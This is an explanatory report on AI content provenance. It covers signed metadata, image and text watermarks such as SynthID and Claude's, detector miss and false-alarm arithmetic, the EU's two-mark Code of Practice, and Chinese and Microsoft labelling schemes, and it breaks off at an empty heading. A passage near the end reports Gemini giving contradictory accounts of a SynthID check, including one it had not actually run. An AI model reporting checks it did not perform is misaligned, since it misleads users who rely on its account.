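# Designing AI safeguards that assume partial failure of provenance and detection

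## How AI content is marked and detected, and how to count the misses

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell apart from human work. Companies that run these systems can mark their output so that software can recognise it later, and since August 2026 European law has required generative AI providers to do so. Anyone else can run a detector, a program that examines a finished item and estimates whether AI made it. Newsrooms, universities and social media platforms have an interest in both marking and detection. Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since.

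All of these techniques miss some AI-made items, and some also flag genuine ones. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of marking methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded that no method is foolproof, and they expect the most capable attackers to defeat even state-of-the-art versions. Anyone who relies on these checks therefore needs a plan for what gets through, based on how each technique works, what ordinarily breaks it, and how many misses to expect.

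*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 bills, laws and policy documents from the United States and the European Union and found that policy writers use key terms inconsistently. Public debate often uses "AI watermarking" for several unrelated mechanisms. The paper uses "watermark" only for a detectable pattern inside the content itself. This distinction matters because a pattern inside a picture and a note attached to a picture fail in different ways.

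### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content. A photograph's file may hold the date and the camera model, and anybody with editing software can change either. Signed metadata adds cryptographic protection. Under C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), the main open standard, the tool that makes or edits a file writes a record of what it did. It adds a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do, and signs the record with a private key. Verification software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. The check fails if someone has altered the content or the record after signing.

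A successful check shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true when it was signed. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it, and so could make a signing program sign something false.

For a provenance record to reach the viewer, the toolmaker must sign the file, every program and platform along the way must keep the record, and the last one must display it. When this fails, it is usually by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break the metadata. Someone who screenshots a picture to send to a friend unintentionally makes a new file without the record.

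*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that because anyone can remove a provenance record, the only real deterrent is to treat a file without one as suspect. That makes sense only once nearly everything, including human work, carries a signature, and no medium is close to that.

### Watermarks

A watermark sits in the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image uses one neural network to make slight changes to the pixels of a finished image and another to detect the mark. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, under 30 common alterations such as added noise and changes to colour or geometry. They set the detector to flag only 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. It caught 99.98% of the marked images when the alterations varied in strength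 and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. Seven rival methods caught between 54% and 83% under the severe settings. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover everyday damage. The researchers treat deliberate removal as a separate problem and think perfect security against it is impossible.

Text is much harder to watermark than images, because it has no spare pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. A text watermark changes how that draw is made. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method used by Google's SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text samples several candidate tokens and scores each one using a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the next token through a knockout tournament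 in which the higher score wins each match. Readers don't notice the watermark. A detector with the same key recomputes the score of every token in a passage and takes the average, which should be slightly higher for marked text than for human writing.

A slightly high share of favoured words becomes convincing evidence of a watermark only over many words. Suppose, for illustration, that a key favours half of the possible words at each step, so that about 50% of the words in human text are favoured, and that the watermark raises this to 60%. If the detector is set to flag at most 1% of human passages, it can flag a 20-word passage only when at least 16 of the words are favoured, which happens in about 5% of marked passages. It catches about 69% of marked passages at 200 words and practically all of them at 1,000.

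OpenAI's measurements of its own text watermark fall in the same region. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-alarm target, and the headline gives what is left after somebody changes a quarter of the words. In a separate test across the 24 official EU languages, on a help page about provenance signals, OpenAI reports catching 69.0% of samples in Spanish, the best case, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst, before it turned up the signal in the weaker languages. I̶n̶

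 OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company concedes that text watermarking and detection are early technologies with significant limitations.

Some text, whatever its length, offers no word choices for a watermark to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Computer code is full of such forced choices. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models, detection on code stayed near chance.

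The provider has to add any watermark and then let others check for it. Anthropic opens its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI takes applications from research and academic institutions. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started the family of methods that includes Claude's watermark, told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that the lack of effective detection tools for the public was disappointing. Some models have no cooperating provider, since anyone can download an open model and run it without a watermark, and Young and colleagues expect malicious users to do so.

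### Fingerprints and AI detectors

Fingerprinting finds copies of known content without altering it. A service computes a hash of an item it holds, stores the hash in a database, and compares new uploads with it. A hard hash matches only exact copies, while a soft hash, computed from a reduced version of the item, still matches after small edits. Platforms use the method to find copies of known illegal or harmful images. It cannot match a newly generated picture, because somebody must have identified and stored the item beforehand. Two different pictures can also produce the same soft hash, which is why Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each match. They do not consider fingerprinting a route to high-confidence results.

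An AI detector is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to label content as human or AI. It judges from the content alone, so it needs nobody's cooperation and is often the only check available for the output of an open model. Text detectors look for patterns of phrasing, such as the frequent use of "quietly" that Anthropic mentions in AI models' writing. Susser and colleagues describe this as a search for imperfections in how developers trained the model. Detector builders are therefore in a race with developers who are trying to remove those imperfections, and a detector can become outdated with the next model release.

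Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors for images and video are about 95% accurate on generators they already cover, when nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors do far worse, and published attacks have cut the share of deepfakes caught to below 30% in some cases. Even without an attacker, a detector can flag a person's genuine work as AI-generated, at rates that vary widely between tools. Young and colleagues argue that improving a detector can, paradoxically, make its remaining misses more damaging, because people trust it more.

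### What "no mark found" means

Failing to find a mark in an item is weak evidence that a human made it. The item may come from a model that adds no marks, or from another company's model with a different key. It may predate the marking scheme, or come from a product that the scheme does not cover. It may have lost its mark when somebody cropped, compressed, translated or paraphrased it, or it may have been too short to hold one. OpenAI's public checking tool therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing. Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same file. OpenAI's developer guide includes a sample result in which an image has valid signed metadata but no detectable watermark.

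A detected mark is good evidence that a particular company's tool processed the item at some point, but it does not show whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited it. A person's own essay also carries the mark after Claude translates it. Young and colleagues also describe a way to discredit real photographs. An attacker feeds the genuine picture to a generator, gets back a near-copy, and publicizes a detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic.

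### Counting the misses

Three numbers are enough to predict how a check will perform. The miss rate, m, is the share of AI-made items that the check fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of human-made or genuine items that it flags. The base rate, S, is the share of all items that are AI-made. Unlike m and f, S depends on where the check is used, and it usually matters as much as the other two.

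Take N items. Of these, N × S are AI-made, and the check flags a share 1 − m of them. The other N × (1 − S) are human-made, and the check flags a share f of those. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels:

share of flags that are right = S(1 − m) / [S(1 − m) + (1 − S)f]

The AI-made items that pass are the residue:

residue = N × S × m

When several checks run in sequence, m in this formula is the share of AI-made items that get past all of them. Calculating m takes some care because checks often miss the same items.

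Now run a check with m = 10% and f = 1% over 100,000 items. Only the base rate changes between the rows.

| Base rate | AI items caught | AI items missed | Human items flagged | Flags that are right | AI share of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 50 | 995 | 31% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 950 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 99% | 9% |

When a check wrongly flags 1% of human items and misses 10% of AI items, its most common error depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are AI-made. At a base rate of 0.5%, more than two-thirds of its flags land on human items, because 1% of the human items outnumber all the AI ones. At 50%, its flags are almost always right, but about one in eleven unflagged items is AI-made. False flags outnumber misses until the base rate reaches S = f / (m + f), where f is the false positive rate and m is the miss rate.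 For this check, S is about 9%, and misses are more common above it.

The same arithmetic shows how editing weakens a text watermark. With OpenAI's 17% catch rate in the 5% row and the false-alarm rate still at 1%, the detector catches 850 AI items and misses 4,150. It still flags 950 human items, so only 47% of its flags are right, and each flag is much weaker evidence than before.

A published miss rate may also cover only part of the AI content in circulation. Suppose a watermark detector catches 90% of one company's output, and that company's model produced 40% of the AI text in circulation. The detector then catches 36% of all AI text, so m in the residue formula is 64%. A single "accuracy" figure can mislead too, because a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate when 5% of items are AI-made.

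The base rate S is seldom known in advance, but it can be estimated from the share F of everything that a check flags, using S = (F − f) / (1 − m − f). In the middle row, F is 5.45%, so S is 5%. The estimate is only as accurate as m and f, which someone has to measure on the same sort of material. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are generally better used for this kind of estimate. They compare it to testing wastewater for disease, which tracks an outbreak in a town without diagnosing individuals.

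### When a test finds no errors

A tool that made no mistakes in testing, as vendors sometimes report, can still make a fair number in use. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for n above 30.

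A detector that wrongly flags none of 300 human essays may still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 100 in every 10,000 human essays. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 human essays with no false alarms. The tests must also be independent, so 300 essays by ten students count as far fewer than 300 tests.

Even a test with no misses can't rule out a small miss rate. In the SynthID-Image tests, the detector caught 100.00% of unaltered watermarked photographs. No misses in 10,000 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.03%. Google says it has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames, and 0.03% of ten billion is three million. The deployed version differs from the one tested, so this figure only illustrates the scale and doesn't estimate Google's actual misses.

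### Downstream safeguards

Better marks and detectors reduce the amount of AI content that goes undetected, but any check that sometimes misses will still let some through. A downstream safeguard limits the harm from that content after the check has missed it. Suppose a company's bookkeeper gets a letter, on a supplier's letterhead and in its usual style, asking for future payments to go to a new bank account. The bookkeeper calls the supplier on the number already on file before changing anything. If the letter is fake, the call exposes it, whether a person or an AI system wrote it and whether or not a detector flagged it.

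## Europe's rule that AI output carry two marks

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to mark the content their AI systems generate, so that fewer fakes go unnoticed. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who puts a generative system on the European market has had to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Companies that fall short risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

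Article 50(2) leaves the choice of technique open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by six independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, fills that gap. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission offers signatories a simpler and more predictable way to show compliance, since regulators will mainly check whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50(2) and prove it by other means.

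### Two layers for files, one for loose text

The drafters thought that in most cases, especially for content that circulates online, no single technique can meet all four requirements. Anyone's software can read signed metadata, but a screenshot loses it, and usually only the maker's detector can find a watermark. The Code therefore requires at least two layers on images, audio, video and any text in a file such as a PDF, Word document or web page. One is digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and the other is an imperceptible watermark. A company may use something else, even a single technique, if it can prove to regulators that the alternative performs at least as well.

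Free-form text, such as text copied from a chat window, has no file to hold a record, so its only layer is the watermark, which is weaker in text than in any other medium. The Code exempts very short text. Above 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, companies have to apply the watermark, even though the drafters accept that it will be less reliable on shorter passages than on very long ones.

Companies may add fingerprinting, or keep a log of their systems' output and compare suspicious items with it, but neither is enough alone. A log could in principle catch text with too few possible word choices to carry a watermark, but it requires storing users' output, and the drafters left it optional, citing privacy, security, scale and cost. They also left AI detectors optional because they judged detectors that work without a mark not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements.

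### No ceiling on errors

Signatories must measure how often their detectors err, both on untouched content and on content that has been compressed, cropped, screenshotted, or printed and scanned. The samples must vary in length and subject, and companies must show low error rates on both their own marked output and other content. The drafters set no maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. There is no agreed benchmark yet, so each company tests against its own and supplies documentation if a regulator asks. A company whose text watermark misses 20% of 200-token passages and another whose watermark misses 60% could both plausibly comply.

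There is a reasonable case for not setting a maximum miss rate. Detectors found Google's image watermark in more than 99% of marked pictures after ordinary damage, and text watermarks are much less reliable, so a single limit would be trivial for images and impossible for text. Separate limits for each medium would avoid this, but they would date quickly, and the Commission has promised only to hold a review at least every two years. However, a newsroom or university planning for misses needs to know m, the miss rate, to estimate its residue, and the Code doesn't require anyone to publish m.

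The Code also applies its quality requirements to all of a company's marks together rather than to each one. That fits the idea of layers, but it makes any combined figure depend on whether and how the testers altered the files. Signed metadata identifies nearly all unaltered files, however poor the watermark, but only the watermark can identify a file that has been screenshotted. A platform that strips metadata on upload needs to know how well the watermark performs alone, which a combined score can hide.

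The Code requires companies to provide detection free of charge, and to offer it to the general public wherever the public may come across the content. For watermarks in free-form text, however, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, because it can give misleading or low-confidence results. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors exist. Until then, a person who receives a suspicious letter may be unable to check it for a watermark.

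Even an expert has to know which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together by supporting a common method for sending queries to the right detector, putting a public signpost in the content that identifies which detector to use, joining a shared detection service, or doing something comparable.

### How Claude's text watermark works, word by word

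Anthropic announced Claude's watermark in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to Europe. The watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which holds a tournament between candidate words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". If the model gives each word a probability of one half, a random number would normally decide between them. In the simplest form of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), the tournament decides instead.

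1. Software combines the secret key with the last few words (four tokens, in the published experiments) and computes a number from them. The same key and the same words always produce the same number.
2. That number gives every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. The model draws two candidates using its usual probabilities. If their scores differ, the word with the 1 wins. If the scores are equal, chance decides.
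4. The winner goes into the text, and the process starts again from the new last few words.

Half the time the two draws are the same word, which scores 1 with probability ½. Otherwise the words differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 with probability ¾. On average the chosen word scores ½ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625, while words chosen without the key average 0.5. The detector looks for this difference. The key is as likely to favour "grey" as "overcast", so over many sentences each word still appears half the time.

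The same reasoning works for any set of candidates. If p stands for each word's probability, the two draws coincide with probability Σp², the sum of the squares, and so for one round:

average score = ½ + ¼ × (1 − Σp²)

When one word has a probability of 1, as "Mathematica" nearly does after "Principia", Σp² is 1 and the average stays at ½, so the text carries no mark at that point. If one word has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the other 1%, the average rises only to 0.505.

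Proofreading by Claude leaves too little of the watermark to detect. Over 500 human-written words, the average score has a standard deviation of about 0.022. If Claude wrote all 500 words, choosing each from two equally likely options, the average would be more than five standard deviations higher. If a person writes the 500 words and Claude changes ten of them, the average rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small for any detector to distinguish from chance.

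Real systems use more than three rounds and eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round adds some evidence per word, but less than the one before. They also describe a stronger setting, with more than two words in each match, that makes the mark easier to detect but skews the model's word choices. The miss rate therefore depends partly on how much quality a company chooses to give up. Google tested the gentler setting on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss in users' ratings. Detection may also get harder as AI improves, because larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word.

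With false alarms held at 1%, Nemecek and colleagues detected the watermark in 39% of passages from two small open models at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty to watermark begins. At 400 tokens they detected it in 59% of passages from one model and 56% from the other. They used the simplest scoring method, and Anthropic's detector may do better, as OpenAI reports its own does. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has published neither its settings nor its error rates. Anthropic doesn't apply the mark where an exact output is required, and outsiders don't know what share of Claude's output that leaves unmarked.

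A positive result means that the word choices in a passage fit Claude's key more closely than they usually would by chance. At a 39% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, about a third of a newsroom's positives would be false if 5% of the 200-token passages it checks came from Claude.

A correctly detected mark can still mislead people about who wrote something. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of communications staff who draft a press release themselves, use Claude only to clean up, translate or format it, and end up with an AI signature on the document. Translation would mark the text, but a light clean-up probably wouldn't. Claude also attaches signed metadata to supported files it processes, whoever wrote the contents, so a press release could carry one mark and not the other.

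A watermark check may come back negative because of a developer's settings. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose output may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the settings that control how often the model picks less likely words.

### Where one mark covers for the other

The argument for two layers is that they fail on different occasions. OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark on its images, reasoning that metadata supplies detail and the watermark preserves a signal if the metadata is lost. A field test from September 2026 gives this some support. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten widely used AI tools, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from an empty account, and downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms seemed to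 have stripped most of the signals, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their own companies' signals. Both tools look for the SynthID watermark, so it probably survived when the metadata did not.

However, using freely available tools, the researchers found both metadata and a watermark in only five of the 17 files, all from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. The tools would have missed any watermark that only its maker can read. The platforms put an AI label on 13 of the 17 uploads of those five files (76%) and on 23 of the 42 uploads of the rest (55%). Gemini's two files account for seven of the 13 labelled uploads, so the difference may be due more to Gemini than to having two layers.

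The argument for two marks doesn't apply to loose text, which carries only one. Even for images, how much the second mark adds depends on how often both fail on the same file.

### What defeats both marks

Neither layer works if a tool adds no marks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 popular image generators before the rule applied and found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19 (38%). Eight of the ten companies that used their own models in their own products marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did, and most of those 40 ran on someone else's model. Gemini was the only generator in which they found both metadata and an invisible watermark, so almost all of them had to change to meet the two-layer standard.

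The audit also found that marks can be lost when one company builds on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs offer watermarking software with their open models, yet many apps built on those models produced images without the watermark. The legal duty to mark output falls on whoever offers the finished system, and the Code only encourages model developers to build the watermark in.

The European Commission (2026) counted 103 signatories to the marking section on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Adobe, Runway and the companies behind the Grok and Kling generators were not on the list. However, signing is a poor guide to what a company does. In the September test, files from Adobe, Runway and Grok all carried signed metadata that a public tool could verify, but the file from Meta AI did not.

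Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The images and text they had already produced carry no marks and will keep circulating.

Determined people can also remove marks. The Code requires companies to test their marks against tampering and, except for open-source systems, to forbid tampering in their terms of use. But the drafters concede that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance.

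Detectors are missing as well. In August 2026 the online publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS found that seven of 13 large providers of AI tools had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every test image made with its own company's tool. Europe's transition period for older systems was still running, but a California law with a similar requirement already applied in full.

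A surviving mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-made posts (33%) across five platforms. Its second, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table compares those results with the September ones.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
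|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing because they cover different tools, and a handful of files per platform can change a percentage a lot. Labelling has probably improved since 2025 but remains patchy, and in September most of the failures happened after the generator had marked the file. The researchers' free tools could read a signal in 15 of the 17 files, and those 15 files accounted for 18 of the 23 unlabelled uploads. TikTok reads C2PA metadata, according to its own policy, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried a valid C2PA record.

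Different formats cause some of these misses. In its report on the March audit, IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, said Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had recorded the images' AI origin in an IPTC field, and Indicator found that it did not appear to have attached a C2PA record. The Code's 2027 deadline applies to watermark detectors, so it wouldn't by itself make a platform read a metadata field it ignores. The Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent labels among the steps very large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't require platforms to use them.

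Uploading fresh, untampered files is also an easier test than ordinary use. AI Forensics, a group that audits platforms, found in 2025 that about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Nobody knows how many of the other 29 had marks when they were generated. The count of 43 is probably too low, because the researchers classed a post as AI-made only when they could see clear signs of it. In the wider sample of 500 posts, five they had classed as genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label.

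## What to tell the public when a check is inconclusive

Files often reach a platform with damaged marks or none, so the platform can't always tell whether AI made them. Microsoft's researchers advise showing the public only results that are close to certain. Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rule has required platforms to publish weaker results as well, in wording that varies with the evidence.

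### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues started from a favourable case, in which a company generates a picture on its own secure servers, attaches a signed C2PA record, adds a watermark that carries an ID number, and stores a fingerprint. The ID number and the fingerprint each lead to a copy of the signed record in the company's database. The researchers then listed what a checker might find after edits, attacks and database errors. The attached record may match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks can each end in five ways, including finding a stored record that doesn't match the file or getting no response from the database.

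They arrived at 60 combinations and sorted them into five states.

| State | What the checker has found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | The attached record matches the file | 16 | High |
| Match | The attached record is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored record that matches | 4 | High |
| Possible match | Only the fingerprint leads to a stored record that matches | 8 | Low or lowest |
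| Media modified | A check leads to a stored record, but the file has changed | 10 | Low or lowest |
| Indeterminate | The evidence is missing, contradictory or unavailable | 22 | Low, lowest or none |

Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence, but the share of files that do may not be a third, because the combinations aren't equally likely. In 16 of the 20, the attached record matches the file and the other two checks can't change the result, so these are effectively one case. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA is more common.

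High confidence means only that the file and the signer's statements about it are the same as when the signer signed them. There are two ways to establish this:

- **The record is still attached.** It has a trusted signer's signature, and its hash matches the file.
- **The watermark recovers the record.** Somebody has stripped or replaced the attached record, but the watermark's ID number leads to the stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

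The recovery route helps when a platform strips the metadata but leaves the picture unchanged. It doesn't help with a screenshot or a recompressed upload. The watermark may well survive, but the file's contents change, so the hash no longer matches and the result drops to low confidence.

Young and colleagues don't accept the watermark without the hash because a robust watermark survives editing, so finding one doesn't show whether somebody has since swapped a face in the picture. Detection is also probabilistic, and a skilled attacker could copy the watermark from one picture into another. The detector would then return a valid ID that belongs to a different picture.

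They therefore advise public checking tools to consider showing only high-confidence results. A tool that shows weaker ones should clearly set them apart. Journalists, civil society groups and forensic investigators could still see the weaker signals, since they would weigh them against other evidence. Restricting access can also improve security, because an attacker who can query a watermark detector freely may work out how to remove or forge the mark.

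Microsoft has not promised to follow this advice. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, avoided the question when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley who was not involved in the study, thought industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public but would not solve the problem.

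### China's three notices

China's graded wording comes from Article 6 of the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). It distinguishes three situations, and in each the platform must put a conspicuous notice near the content. The platform must also write the grade into the file's metadata, using codes from a mandatory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

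| What the platform finds | What the notice tells users | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content might be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The firmest notice is based on evidence that is weak by Microsoft's standards. The Chinese standard reserves a metadata field for a company's digital signature but doesn't require anyone to use it, and it makes watermarks optional. Unsigned labels are easy to add or delete. The Measures forbid maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing labels, which may deter forgers but doesn't help platforms detect forgeries.

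The middle grade is also odd, because an uploader who admits to using AI is usually right, yet the notice says only that the content "might" be AI-generated. Readers would struggle to tell this from "suspected", which reports a platform's guess. Naming the source of the information ("the uploader says AI made this") would be clearer.

Differences in platforms' technical capacity explain some of these choices. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, a bureau head at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Yu wrote that watermarking was too complex for many small and medium-sized platforms. The rule doesn't require platforms to detect unmarked AI content either, because their ability to do so varies. Four months after the rule took effect, the big platforms had put notices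 on more than 220 million items. Yu gave no breakdown by grade and no error rates. In a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, 60% of respondents thought the labels helped them identify AI content.

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), which reviewed the first ten months, is less favourable. In early June, the review still found many obviously AI-made videos without labels on the social platforms WeChat and Rednote (Xiaohongshu). Platforms also flagged people's own work. Digital artists complained so often of "may contain AI" notices that some began livestreaming their drawing to prove they had made it themselves. OCPL notes that no binding standard sets how well a platform must detect AI content already in circulation.

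On a large platform, even a small false-alarm rate can mislabel many human-made posts. OCPL estimates that Rednote gets more than nine million posts a day. Suppose 5% were AI-made and Rednote ran a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on all of them. Every day, it would wrongly label about 85,000 human-made posts as suspected AI. If someone reposted one of those files, the code in its metadata could carry the mistake to the next platform.

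### Correct marks that mislead

An accurate mark can still give the wrong impression. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool and erases a minor detail. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-modified and adds its watermark. A platform that reads only the watermark may label the picture "AI-generated", which lets the attacker dismiss a real event as fake.

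One proposed remedy is for checking tools to give more detail about the few results they do show. A tool could outline the part of the picture that changed and, where possible, put a small copy of the original beside it. Viewers could then see, for example, that the edit had removed a lamp post and not a person. This works only if the signed record survives, because a watermark has little room for data and usually can't hold the editing history.

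An ordinary photo can also end up with an AI mark when no attacker is involved. Photo apps can apply AI touch-ups automatically, so a person may not know that a picture has had any. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (Chawake, 2026) reports that Apple now puts Google's watermark on some AI-edited photos, so more ordinary snapshots will carry an AI mark.

Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026) describes a widely shared war photograph that the news agency AFP examined in March 2026. It showed a kneeling US pilot facing a Kuwaiti local. The pilot appeared to have four fingers on each hand, and the picture contained a SynthID watermark. AFP gave it as an example of authentic images that people had "enhanced" with AI. Labeling it only as "AI-generated" would have suggested that the scene never happened, but leaving it unlabeled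 would have given viewers no warning that AI had altered the details.

Watermark results are hard to report to the public, as Google's own tools show. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. When The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini chatbot about an image from the White House in January, Gemini first said that SynthID had detected AI manipulation, then that the picture was an authentic photograph, and finally that SynthID showed it was not made with Google AI. Gemini had not run the SynthID check on the second attempt, and a chatbot that may skip the check is a poor way to report its result.

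### Marks that contradict each other

Signed metadata and watermarks can also disagree, and Europe's two-mark rule will put both on more files. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such conflicts. They generated 500 images with an open model, added Meta's invisible watermark, Pixel Seal, and signed each image with two different C2PA records. One record correctly identified the image as AI-generated. The other listed only an edit in a photo editor and omitted the field for the image's origin. The C2PA standard allows this omission, so the researchers didn't have to break any cryptography.

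The researchers uploaded one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify website. With the accurate record attached, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the other record, it showed a human edit and didn't mention AI. In both cases, its only warning was that it didn't recognise the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate. The site doesn't check for watermarks.

Their solution is to run both checks and compare the results:

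1. Verify the signed record and note whether it discloses AI generation.
2. Decode the watermark's 256 bits and count it as present if more than 75% are correct. An unmarked image gets about half of them right by chance.
3. Flag the file if the record is valid and doesn't disclose AI, but the watermark is present.

The check sorted all 3,500 test files correctly. The watermark survived compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot, and at least 90% of the bits were correct in every damaged image. However, the 3,500 files were versions of the same 500 pictures, so by the rule of three an error rate of up to 0.6% in any one condition remains plausible. If an attacker removes the watermark, nothing contradicts the misleading record and the check passes the file.

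The experiment also contained no real photographs. A real photo retouched with an AI tool and then exported from an editor that recorded only the manual changes would produce the same conflict. Nemecek and colleagues call files in this group "authenticated fakes", which is too strong for a public label. The conflict shows that the signed history is incomplete, but someone still has to find out how much AI changed.

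Microsoft's procedure would miss the conflict because it stops as soon as an attached record matches the file. Stopping there is reasonable when a company generates and signs a picture on its own servers, as in the case the study started from, but riskier when the signer is an editing program with no information about how the picture was originally made. A tool could run the watermark check anyway and, if the watermark and the record disagree, show both findings without choosing between them.

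### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

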